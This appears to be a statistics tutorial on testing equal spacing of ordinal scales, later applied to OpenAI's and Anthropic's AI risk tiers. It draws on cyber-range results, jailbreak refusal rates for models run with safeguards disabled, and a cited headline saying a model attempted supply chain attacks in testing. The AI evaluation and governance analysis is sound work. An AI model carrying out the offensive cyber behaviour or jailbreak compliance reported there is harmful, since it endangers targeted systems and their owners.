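The P values are also unreliable. A chi-squared distribution is a good approximation when the expected counts are reasonably large, but here the expected number of malformations is below one in each of the top two levels. UCLA OARC's output includes a warning that 30% of the cells have expected counts below five. Comparing the 38 heaviest drinkers with everyone else gives a chi-squared statistic of 7.36 and a nominal P value of 0.007. But the actual chance of at least one malformation in 38 births, at the overall rate of 2.86 per 1,000,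 is about 10%.

The likelihood ratio, another standard statistic, compares how probable the data are with a separate rate for each level and with one common rate. It is usually close to the ordinary chi-squared when data are plentiful, but here it is only 6.20 (P = 0.18). Logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log odds of the outcome, can split this total in a similar way. The departure from the line is about 4.4 for equal spacing (P = 0.22) and 1.95 for midpoints (P = 0.58), so neither spacing is rejected.

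Even the evidence for a trend depends on the approximation. With midpoint scores, the P value of 0.010 given earlier comes from a standard error that assumes drinking and malformations are unrelated. The same output lists a P value of 0.19 for the same correlation, from a standard error that drops this assumption. Brownstein and Cai cite evidence that the Cochran–Armitage test can give too many false alarms when the groups differ greatly in size, even in large samples, and fixing the scores in advance does not prevent this.

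Agresti (1999), in *Modelling Ordered Categorical Data*, recommends chi-squared checks of a model's fit only when the table is "not overly sparse". Exact tests avoid the chi-squared approximation. Mehta and Patel (1997), in *Exact Inference for Categorical Data*, describe a kind that holds the row and column totals fixed, considers every table with those totals, and adds up the probabilities of the tables at least as extreme as the observed one. If there are too many tables to go through, a computer can sample them, as the drinking example in R Documentation does with 1,000 random rearrangements.

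An exact test of linearity needs one more restriction, because its null hypothesis allows a trend of any strength. In the logistic version, the analyst also fixes the sum of the affected cases' scores (37.5 drinks with midpoints), which removes the unknown slope from the calculation. The resulting P value is trustworthy, but the top level still has only one case. Merging the top three levels doesn't help much either. Together they have 958 births and 2.7 expected malformations, and the three levels left after merging allow only one degree of freedom for testing departure from linearity.

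### The same test as a comparison of regressions

Regression extends the linearity test to other kinds of outcome and can adjust for other variables. The analyst fits two models to the same data. In the first, the tier enters as a number, with a single slope b. In the second, each tier above the lowest gets its own effect, through k − 1 dummy (yes-or-no) variables. The first model is the special case of the second in which the effects are b, 2b, 3b and so on. If the second model fits much better, the steps have unequal effects.

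For a continuous outcome, such as life satisfaction, the comparison uses the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total squared distance between the observations and the model's predictions:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / (k − 2)] / [RSS₂ / (n − k)].

In the simulated income data, the residual standard deviation is 9.72 for the straight line and 6.86 for the separate classes. With 100 people and four classes, RSS₁ is roughly 9.72² × 98 = 9,260 and RSS₂ is roughly 6.86² × 96 = 4,520. This gives an F of about 50, well above the 3.1 needed to reject equal steps at the 5% level. For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst compares likelihoods instead, as in the logistic split above.

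The F-test assumes independent observations with about the same spread in every tier. *An Active Set Algorithm to Estimate Parameters in Generalized Linear Models* (2009) points out that dummy variables, which the second model uses, ignore the order of the levels, so their estimated effects may not rise from one level to the next. The test therefore has less power to detect unequal steps that all go up, because it also allows for zigzag patterns that an analyst may have good reason to rule out.

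With many levels, there are many departures from the line to estimate (k − 2). In *Testing linearity and relevance of ordinal predictors*, Gertheiss and Oehrlein (2011) propose treating them as random draws with a common variance and testing whether that variance is zero. In their simulations, this test was often more powerful than the F-test, especially with a moderate or large number of levels.

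Polynomial contrasts break the departure into pieces with a recognisable shape. A contrast is a weighted sum of the tier averages, with weights that add up to zero. For four tiers the standard weights are:

| Contrast | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Income example (30, 60, 70, 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 145 |
| Quadratic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −25 |
| Cubic | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 15 |

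The quadratic contrast is the last gap minus the first, here 5 − 30 = −25. The cubic contrast is the total distance from bottom to top minus three times the middle gap, here 45 − 30 = 15. Both are zero when the steps are equal, and testing them jointly is the same as the comparison of regressions. Testing only the quadratic contrast is a mistake, because it is also zero for unequal gaps such as 10, 25 and 10.

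R uses these polynomial contrasts by default for ordered predictors. Bürkner and Charpentier (2020), in *Modelling monotonic effects of ordinal predictors in Bayesian regression models*, criticise the default because it assumes equally spaced categories and gives estimates that are hard to interpret. The first objection is weaker when equal spacing is the hypothesis being tested, because the weights are correct if the hypothesis is true. Rayner and Best use a more careful version for contingency tables, with polynomials that depend on both the scores and the share of observations in each category.

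### Estimating each gap's share

The alternative that Bürkner and Charpentier propose, monotonic effects, makes the outcome move in one direction but lets the data determine the size of each step. *A constrained regression model for an ordinal response with ordinal predictors* (2018) places this kind of model between the two common treatments, the single number and the separate categories. Number the tiers 0, 1, ..., D. The effect of being in tier x instead of tier 0 is

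b × D × (ζ₁ + ζ₂ + ... + ζ_x),

where b is the average step, positive or negative, and each ζ is one gap's share of the total effect. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. If b is 100/3 and the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the four tiers have effects of 0, 60, 90 and 100. Equal spacing means that every share is 1/D.

The method is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a probability distribution for the shares and updates it with the data. The default distribution treats every possible set of shares as equally likely, so each share averages 1/D. With four gaps, that is a mean of 0.25 with a wide standard deviation of 0.19. An analyst who is more confident that the steps are equal can choose a tighter distribution, such as one with a standard deviation of 0.09.

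In the income data, the method estimates shares of 0.67, 0.26 and 0.07, close to the true values of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. To compare the models, brms predicts each person's answer from a model fitted to everyone else's answers. The log predictive density is 33.8 units lower for the equal-spacing model than for the monotonic model, and the standard error of this difference is 6.7.

Real data can be much less decisive. Bürkner and Charpentier analysed 420 patients with chronic widespread pain, whose difficulty in moving around clinical staff had rated from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem). The outcome was the patients' own assessment of their physical health. It fell by 2.7 points per level on average, and these were the shares:

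| Step | Share of total effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.23–0.55 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.11 | 0.01–0.27 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.36 | 0.15–0.55 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.15 | 0.01–0.35 |

The first step is estimated to be more than three times as large as the second, but every interval includes 0.25. The equal-spacing model also predicted the patients' answers almost as well, with a difference of 0.59 and a standard error of 1.90.

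Dropping the assumption of equal steps does little harm to prediction. In simulations by Bürkner and Charpentier, a straight line predicted best when the true steps were equal, but monotonic effects, which allow unequal steps in a single direction, predicted almost as well. When the true steps were unequal but all in the same direction, monotonic effects did as well as or better than every alternative. When the true effect changed direction, they did worse than models without an order restriction.

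### When a test fails to reject equal spacing

The pain study's results were consistent with both equal steps and very unequal ones. This is common, because differences between gaps are much harder to detect than a trend. Suppose the average outcomes in four tiers are 0, 1, 2 and 4, with n observations in each tier and a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the top and bottom tiers is 4, with a standard error of σ√(2/n). The difference between the last gap and the first is only 1, and its standard error is larger, σ√(4/n), because it combines four averages. An analyst would need 32 times as many observations to detect the difference between the gaps as reliably as the difference between the top and bottom tiers.

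In the drinking data, the likelihood-ratio test rejects neither midpoint scores nor equally spaced scores. At most one of these spacings can be right, so failing to reject a spacing is not good evidence for it.

Bayesian estimates need similar care when a predictor has little effect. The data then contain almost no information about each step's share of that effect, so the estimated shares stay close to the prior. Bürkner and Charpentier make this point about overfitting, where it is an advantage. But it can mislead someone trying to validate scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, because the default prior averages out to equal spacing. Estimated shares of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33 from a handful of cases may just reflect the prior.

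The intervals are more useful than the test's yes-or-no result. Narrow intervals close to equal shares give real support for equal spacing, but intervals as wide as those for the pain patients mean that equal spacing has hardly been tested.

### Trend tests for unknown shapes

An analyst who can't defend any spacing may still want to know whether the outcome rises at all. Hothorn, Vaeth and Hothorn (2009), in *Trend tests for the evaluation of exposure-response relationships in epidemiological exposure studies*, explain that no single test is most powerful for every rising pattern. With four levels, if only the top level carries extra risk, the best contrast is −1, −1, −1, 3. That contrast has much less power if risk jumps at the second level and then stays flat, where the best contrast is −3, 1, 1, 1.

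They compute several contrasts and use the largest standardised result, adjusting the P value for having picked the largest. Seven contrasts cover all the rising patterns for four levels. A smaller version uses three, one for each place where a single jump could occur. The contrast with the largest result also suggests where the risk rises. In simulations with three groups and true rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, a related method based on model selection located the jump correctly 98% of the time. But when all three rates were 30%, it found a nonexistent jump in 24% of cases, whereas the contrast test keeps false alarms at the level the analyst sets.

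For the drinking data, the four possible jumps give these chi-squared statistics, before any allowance for choosing the largest:

- any drinking: 0.03
- one or more drinks a day: 6.87
- three or more: 5.00
- six or more: 7.36

A jump in risk at six drinks fits best, but that result depends on a single baby, and a jump at one drink fits almost as well. The evidence that the risk rises somewhere is therefore much stronger than the evidence about where it rises.

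Isotonic tests fit the best set of rates that never falls from one level to the next. Here the fit merges abstainers and light drinkers at 2.7 malformations per 1,000 births and leaves the other three rates unchanged. The resulting statistic is 11.99, the most that any scores in the right order could give, out of a total of 12.08. Comparing it with the usual cutoff of 3.84 would be invalid because the data chose the spacing. The test needs its own reference distribution, which should be exact because the table is so sparse.

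### Linearity depends on the scale of the outcome

All of these tests need an outcome other than the tier itself, and the answer can change with the way the analyst measures it. Take four tiers with an invented annual chance of an incident that doubles at each step, and incidents that cost $1 million, $2 million, $5 million and $20 million:

| Tier | Probability | Log odds | Expected loss ($ million) |
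|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | −4.60 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 2% | −3.89 | 0.04 |
| High | 4% | −3.18 | 0.20 |
| Critical | 8% | −2.44 | 1.60 |

The steps in log odds are 0.70, 0.71 and 0.74, so equal spacing would pass almost any linearity test in a logistic regression. But the last step is four times as large as the first in probability, and about 47 times as large in expected loss.

The simulations by Brownstein and Cai contain the same discrepancy. In one set, the odds of disease rise by 10% for each unit of body mass index (BMI), so the log odds rise in a straight line. But the analysis fits a straight line to the odds ratios of four weight classes. At the middle BMI of each class (17, 23, 28 and 35), the true odds ratios are about 0.56, 1, 1.61 and 3.14. The odds ratio rises three times as much per unit of BMI between the last two classes as between the first two, although the researchers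 call this the linear case.

The estimated gaps also depend on the other predictors in the model, as the stereotype model's scores do. When Bürkner and Charpentier added difficulty in walking to the pain analysis, the effect of difficulty in moving around no longer went steadily in one direction. They attribute this to overlap between the two ratings and to other factors missing from the analysis.

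When risk tiers will be averaged, expected loss is usually the right outcome to use, because an average of expected losses is itself an expected loss. Averaging log odds does not give the average chance of an incident. In the invented example, one Low system and one Critical system have average log odds of −3.52, which corresponds to a 2.9% chance of an incident, while the average of their actual chances is 4.5%.

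## Whether linearity tests can be run on AI companies' risk tiers

Nobody can yet run a proper linearity test on the risk tiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Some of the obstacles, such as the shortage of models, may go away with time, but others come from the purpose of the tiers.

### What the tiers mean now

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reduced these levels to two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the thresholds to three categories:

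| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems on its own, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
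| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The requirements at High also depend on the category. OpenAI needs only stronger security controls for self-improvement, but for cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misuse and, if it uses the model widely in-house, against misalignment.

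OpenAI does not average its risk tiers across categories, and doing so could mislead. Suppose an analyst scores below High as 1, High as 2 and Critical as 3. A model that is High in all three categories averages 2.00, while a model that is Critical in cybersecurity and below High in the other two averages 1.67. The second model looks safer by this measure, but it is the one whose development OpenAI would have to halt.

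Something similar happened in August 2026. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. This one category led OpenAI to tighten its security controls, pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them, and begin monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also led OpenAI to delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

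Anthropic used to organise its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and the ASL standards were sets of such safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that ASLs still describe the protections on existing models, but that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid for future ones. Developers should instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe. The policy describes four thresholds, which a model or a company crosses when its AI systems can:

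- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential;
- stand in for the few specialists who could otherwise develop new weapons of this kind;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets;
- replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

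Each of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy has its own plan, and here too crossing one is enough. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must include an overall assessment of risk, but the policy has no formula for combining the four thresholds. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current on December 2.

A linearity test compares the gaps between adjacent tiers, so it needs at least three ordered tiers. OpenAI's two thresholds make three tiers, counting models below High. Most of Anthropic's thresholds make only two, dividing models into those that have crossed and those that haven't. Its two weapons thresholds could serve as a three-tier scale if every model that crosses the second has also crossed the first. When Anthropic revised its policy in March 2025, it dropped a promise to define tests for each next level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally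 come grouped in discrete levels".

### The missing outcome

The natural outcome to use in a linearity test of OpenAI's tiers is severe harm. But the company's framework defines Critical as a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. When OpenAI first puts a model in that tier, there can't be a record of harm from such models.

Smaller incidents are more common, but collecting enough of them would still take years. Suppose the annual chance of an incident is 2% for a model below High, 4% for a High model and 8% for a Critical one. An analyst who follows four models in each tier for a year has a 56% chance of seeing no incidents. In that case, every tier would have an observed rate of zero, and the analyst couldn't tell whether the steps between tiers are equal or very unequal.

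Evaluation results are much easier to get, but using them is a problem because companies also use them to assign the tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, describes evaluations with preset performance levels that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold.

Testing linearity on the same evaluations that set the tiers would be circular, because the test would measure where the company put its cut-offs. Suppose models' scores on a hacking test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a company calls a model High from 50 and Critical from 90. The average scores in the three tiers are then 25, 70 and 95, with gaps of 45 and 25. If the cut-offs were 30 and 60 instead, the averages would be 15, 45 and 80, with gaps of 30 and 35.

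Real ratings are less mechanical than this. OpenAI makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and out of caution it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This is sensible for safety, but it makes the statistics harder to interpret because the Critical tier then contains models that may only be High. Suppose the true gap is 1 unit from below High to High and 2 units from High to Critical. If half the models rated Critical really have High capability, the Critical average is only 1 unit above the High average, so the two gaps look equal even though the second is really twice the first.

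Outside experts don't always agree with a company's rating either. METR, an independent evaluator with access to extensive non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but called the assessments needed to rule this out "more subjective than we would like".

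### Safeguards change the harm

Even a complete record of harm would not show whether the tiers are equally spaced, because companies apply stronger safeguards at higher tiers. Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a comparison of outcomes mixes the effect of the illness with the effect of the drug. Similarly, good safeguards could make the most capable AI model look harmless.

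This effect could be large. OpenAI's evaluations of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, refused 59%. So Sol complied with 41% and Astra with 8.5%. If attackers sent both models the same requests, Astra would have to succeed 4.8 times as often on the ones it answered to do as much damage as Sol. In hacking tests by the security company Irregular, Astra's success rates were 2.0 to 4.5 times Sol's. On this rough arithmetic, Astra, the Critical model, would do less harm than Sol, and a linearity test would find a negative gap.

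The arithmetic doesn't account for attackers trying again after a refusal, the differences between jailbreak requests and hacking tests, or the possibility that Astra can do far worse things than Sol when it does comply. Still, reversing the order of the tiers doesn't require an unusual assumption.

An analyst could adjust for safeguards in a regression only if some High models had Critical-grade safeguards or some Critical models had weaker ones. Where the tier determines the safeguards, the two rise together and the regression can't separate their effects. The variation that does exist isn't random. OpenAI offered vetted cyber defenders a more permissive version of Sol, according to Axios, but it chose them because it expected them to do no harm.

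The other option is to switch the safeguards off and test what the model can do. This is useful, but it measures capability, and how much harm each level of capability causes remains unknown.

### How many models it would take

Suppose an analyst solves these problems and has a good outcome for models in three tiers. The linearity test then depends on one number, the second difference:

second difference = top average − 2 × middle average + bottom average.

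This is the upper gap minus the lower gap. If each tier has n independent models and the outcomes within a tier have standard deviation σ, its standard error is

σ√[(1 + 4 + 1)/n] = σ√(6/n).

The middle average counts for most of this, since doubling it quadruples its variance.

With four models in each of the three tiers, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 1.22σ, where σ is the standard deviation within a tier. Twelve models and three averages leave nine degrees of freedom, for which the usual 5% cutoff is 2.26 standard errors, so the gaps have to differ by about 2.8σ for the result to be significant. If the true difference is exactly 2.8σ, the test misses it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 3.9σ, so if the first step raises the outcome by σ, the second has to raise it by nearly 5σ.

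A more realistic aim might be to detect a second step twice as large as the first. When the steps are σ and 2σ, this takes about 48 models in each tier, or 144 altogether.

OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity is nowhere near that. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach it, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed. With these two in the top tier and four models in each of the others, the standard error is

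σ√(1/4 + 4/4 + 1/2) = 1.32σ,

and the gaps have to differ by 3.1σ. Even this is generous, because GPT-6.2 Astra is the successor of GPT-6 Astra and probably shares many of its strengths and weaknesses. If the pair count as a single observation, the figure rises to 3.7σ.

Data from future models won't help much to test linearity, because a model's tier will depend almost entirely on its release date. As AI improves, new frontier models will tend to reach the upper tiers, and older ones will make up most of the lower tiers. Newer models may also have more users and better tools, and they face attackers who have had longer to learn, so any of these could explain a difference between tiers.

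### One measured step, from High to Critical

One comparison between neighbouring tiers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from the hardest range so far, a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

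| Model | OpenAI's cyber tier | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

For the tests reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do. No defenders were active on the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Still, the models had to find their own way through a network that AISI had tried to secure. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

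On this outcome, the step from High to Critical is very large. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, and 12 in 12 with one as low as about 74%, but Sol made no progress. These 23 runs are repeated runs of two models, so they count as at most two observations in the power calculation above.

The result can't be turned into a general gap between High and Critical, mainly because the apparent size of the gap depends on the difficulty of the test. Presumably a model below High would fail on Zero Energy just as Sol did. The lower gap would then be 0 percentage points and the upper gap 100, and equal spacing would look absurd. On an easier range that every High model completed and no lower model did, the lower gap would be 100 points and the upper gap 0.

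AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was easier because it simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Sol slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, so Astra would have less room to outscore Sol on that range.

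Tests with a wider spread of difficulty avoid some of this, but they don't agree on a gap either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry an attack through from beginning to end. The last column gives the step in log odds:

| Test | Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) | Step in percentage points | Step in log odds |
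|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 2.35 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 0.89 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 1.14 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 | 1.36 |

The step is more than three times as large on Easy challenges as on Medium ones in percentage points, and more than two and a half times as large in log odds. The difficulty labels are also ordinal, and they are a poor guide to Sol's performance, which was slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

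On a third suite, the Atomic challenges, the models' ranking depends on how results are counted. Irregular reports that Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20. Irregular still found Astra stronger on all three suites. Counting a challenge as solved after a single success, which may be luck, hides differences in reliability.

Success rates on Zero Energy also can't distinguish between models at the top of the scale. Both Astra models solved it every time, but GPT-6 Astra's median run cost about two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's and took nearly three times as long. That difference would matter to an attacker with a limited budget, but it falls entirely within one tier.

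Converting the results to log odds doesn't make the gap measurable, because a success rate of 100% has infinite log odds. Analysts often avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure, but the estimated gap would then depend on how many runs AISI did. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the adjustment gives log(12.5/0.5), or 3.2. For 120 successes in 120 runs, it would give 5.5.

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it with a Critical rating. If OpenAI knew the result when it chose the rating, the tier and the outcome weren't independent. This is less of a worry for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had already flagged its cyber capability in August based on its own evaluations.

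### When a company changes its tiers

An analyst who plots the average AI risk tier each year can't directly compare OpenAI's averages from before and after it changed its thresholds in 2025. A model rated Low in one category and Medium in two would average 1.67 on the old scores of 1 to 4. Under the new thresholds, the same model is below High in all three categories. If the analyst scores "below High" as 1, the average drops to 1.00 even though the model hasn't changed.

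Keeping 3 for High and 4 for Critical still leaves the score below High unclear, because a model rated there might have been a 1 or a 2. A model with one High rating and two lower ones could average from 1.67 to 2.33, a range wide enough to hide a real change or make one appear where there was none.

It is safer to merge Low and Medium in the old data as well and count only the models that reach High or Critical. But these counts are comparable only if the thresholds and categories stay the same, and they haven't. In the same revision, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and split model autonomy into three parts, and only one of these, self-improvement, stayed among the categories it tracks most closely. An analyst would need to rate a set of older models under both versions to see how the labels correspond.

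The meaning of Anthropic's labels has changed even more. In the first version of its policy, an ASL could refer to a model or to the safeguards around it, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. If a chart of ASLs rises over those years, the early increases could reflect more dangerous models and the later ones better safeguards.

The threshold definitions have also changed. In 2025 Anthropic had two levels for automated AI research, one for doing the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy has a single threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress were constant or slowing, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have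 been. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May.

The July version allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes, and this changes what the label applies to. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a spreadsheet with one row per model has no obvious place to record that the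 company has met the threshold.

### Equal numbers for different companies

It is tempting to give each company's top threshold the same number, and so to treat OpenAI's Critical as equal to the most demanding threshold at Anthropic. The definitions don't support this:

| Domain | OpenAI's Critical threshold | Nearest threshold at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Unaided exploits against many hardened systems, or new attack strategies from a goal alone | None |
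| New biological weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes production without people | Replaces scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could make a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| AI research | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Replaces all research staff at a competitive cost, or plausibly causes AI progress to double, with further acceleration likely |

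The simplest case is cybersecurity, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. If Anthropic developed a model exactly as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, the model would have no cyber tier. Scoring the missing tier as zero would make the model look harmless, and leaving it out of the average would have the same effect as filling it in with the average of the company's other ratings.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is higher than Anthropic's threshold, though the two look comparable. Suppose AI tripled the pace of progress at both companies without replacing the research staff or producing a superhuman research agent. Anthropic could be over its threshold while OpenAI was still short of Critical. If an analyst gave both thresholds the same score, Anthropic would appear to have the riskier AI, even though the acceleration was the same.

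The duties attached to the tiers also differ, so a tier's number is a poor guide to how a company will react. If a model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier for biological weapons, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, the company's own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to recommend policies for detecting and responding to the threats.

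Even a single company's scales don't match. OpenAI's governance framework rates cyber risk from Tier 1 to Tier 3. Tier 3 has almost the same wording as Critical, so the same capability could score 3 on this scale and 4 on the 2023 one. The governance framework also covers much smaller harms, starting at incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas the Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or losses at least a hundred times as large. OpenAI has no finished tiers for harmful manipulation and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

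An analyst can still compare companies on a particular capability if one evaluator gives all their models the same test under the same conditions. AISI expects to test frontier models from other companies, and an analyst could compare the success rates, times and costs without assigning scores to the companies' risk tiers.

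## Checking whether another spacing would reverse the comparison

An analyst can use the ratings alone, without outcome data, to check whether a comparison depends on equal spacing. The analyst finds the spacings that would reverse the result and then has to judge whether any of them is believable.

### Splitting the difference between two means

Call the three gaps between Low, Medium, High and Critical d₁, d₂ and d₃. A High result gets the score for Low, plus d₁ for reaching Medium, plus d₂ for reaching High. Averaging over all of a system's results gives

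mean = score for Low + d₁ × (share at or above Medium) + d₂ × (share at or above High) + d₃ × (share at Critical).

Subtracting one system's mean from another's removes the score for Low and leaves an identity:

difference in means = sum over all gaps of (gap × difference in the share at or above the next tier).

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) applies the same identity to regression coefficients. With four tiers, the analyst runs three yes-or-no regressions, one for reaching each tier above Low. The coefficient for any set of scores is the sum of these three coefficients, each multiplied by the gap in score between its tier and the one below. This lets the analyst adjust for other variables, such as test difficulty.

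Take two systems with 20 graded tests each:

| | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Mean with scores 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 2.10 |
| System B | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.05 |

A looks slightly riskier. These are the shares that the identity needs:

| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or above | 75% | 55% | +20 points |
| High or above | 30% | 35% | −5 points |
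| Critical | 5% | 15% | −10 points |

So the difference in means is 0.20d₁ − 0.05d₂ − 0.10d₃, or

(4d₁ − d₂ − 2d₃)/20.

With all three gaps equal to 1, the difference is 1/20, which is A's lead of 0.05 in the first table. If d₁ and d₂ stay at 1, the difference is (3 − 2d₃)/20, which reaches zero at d₃ = 1.5. Anyone who thinks the step from High to Critical is more than 1.5 times as large as each of the other steps should therefore rank B as the riskier system. The order also reverses if only the middle gap changes and it exceeds 2, or if only the bottom gap changes and it falls below 0.75.

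### When no spacing can reverse the order

A dominates B if A's share at or above each tier is at least as large as B's, and larger for at least one tier. In that case, no term in the identity is negative and at least one is positive, so A's mean is higher whatever the gaps between scores. If A has the larger share at or above some tiers and B at or above others, either side can have the higher mean, given a large enough gap at a tier where its share is larger. A comparison of means therefore keeps its direction under all increasing scores exactly when one side dominates.

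Some people will accept a restriction on the gaps, for instance that they never get smaller towards the top of a risk scale. This restriction doesn't settle the order of A and B, because equal spacing puts A ahead and scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 put B ahead by 0.30. It would settle the order if one of B's Low results had been Medium. A's lead over B would then be (3d₁ − d₂ − 2d₃)/20, which can't be positive when d₂ and d₃ are at least as large as d₁. B would tie with A under equal spacing and be ahead whenever the gaps widened towards the top.

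The same change shows that little evidence supports A's lead, because moving one rating by one tier removes it even when the tier scores stay the same.

### The smallest and largest test statistic

With so few tests, luck could explain the difference between A and B. Kimeldorf and colleagues give a way to check whether the statistical significance of a difference depends on the scores. For two groups, they find the smallest and largest t statistic (the difference in means divided by its standard error) that any scores can give, provided the scores never decrease from one category to the next and aren't all equal. If the whole range lies on one side of the cutoff for significance, the choice of scores can't change whether the difference is significant.

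One of their examples compares how 97 smokers and 281 nonsmokers rated an antismoking advertisement, from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". To find the scores that most favour the nonsmokers, start with the nonsmokers' share of the people who gave each answer:

79.5%, 75.0%, 69.0%, 74.4%, 78.4%.

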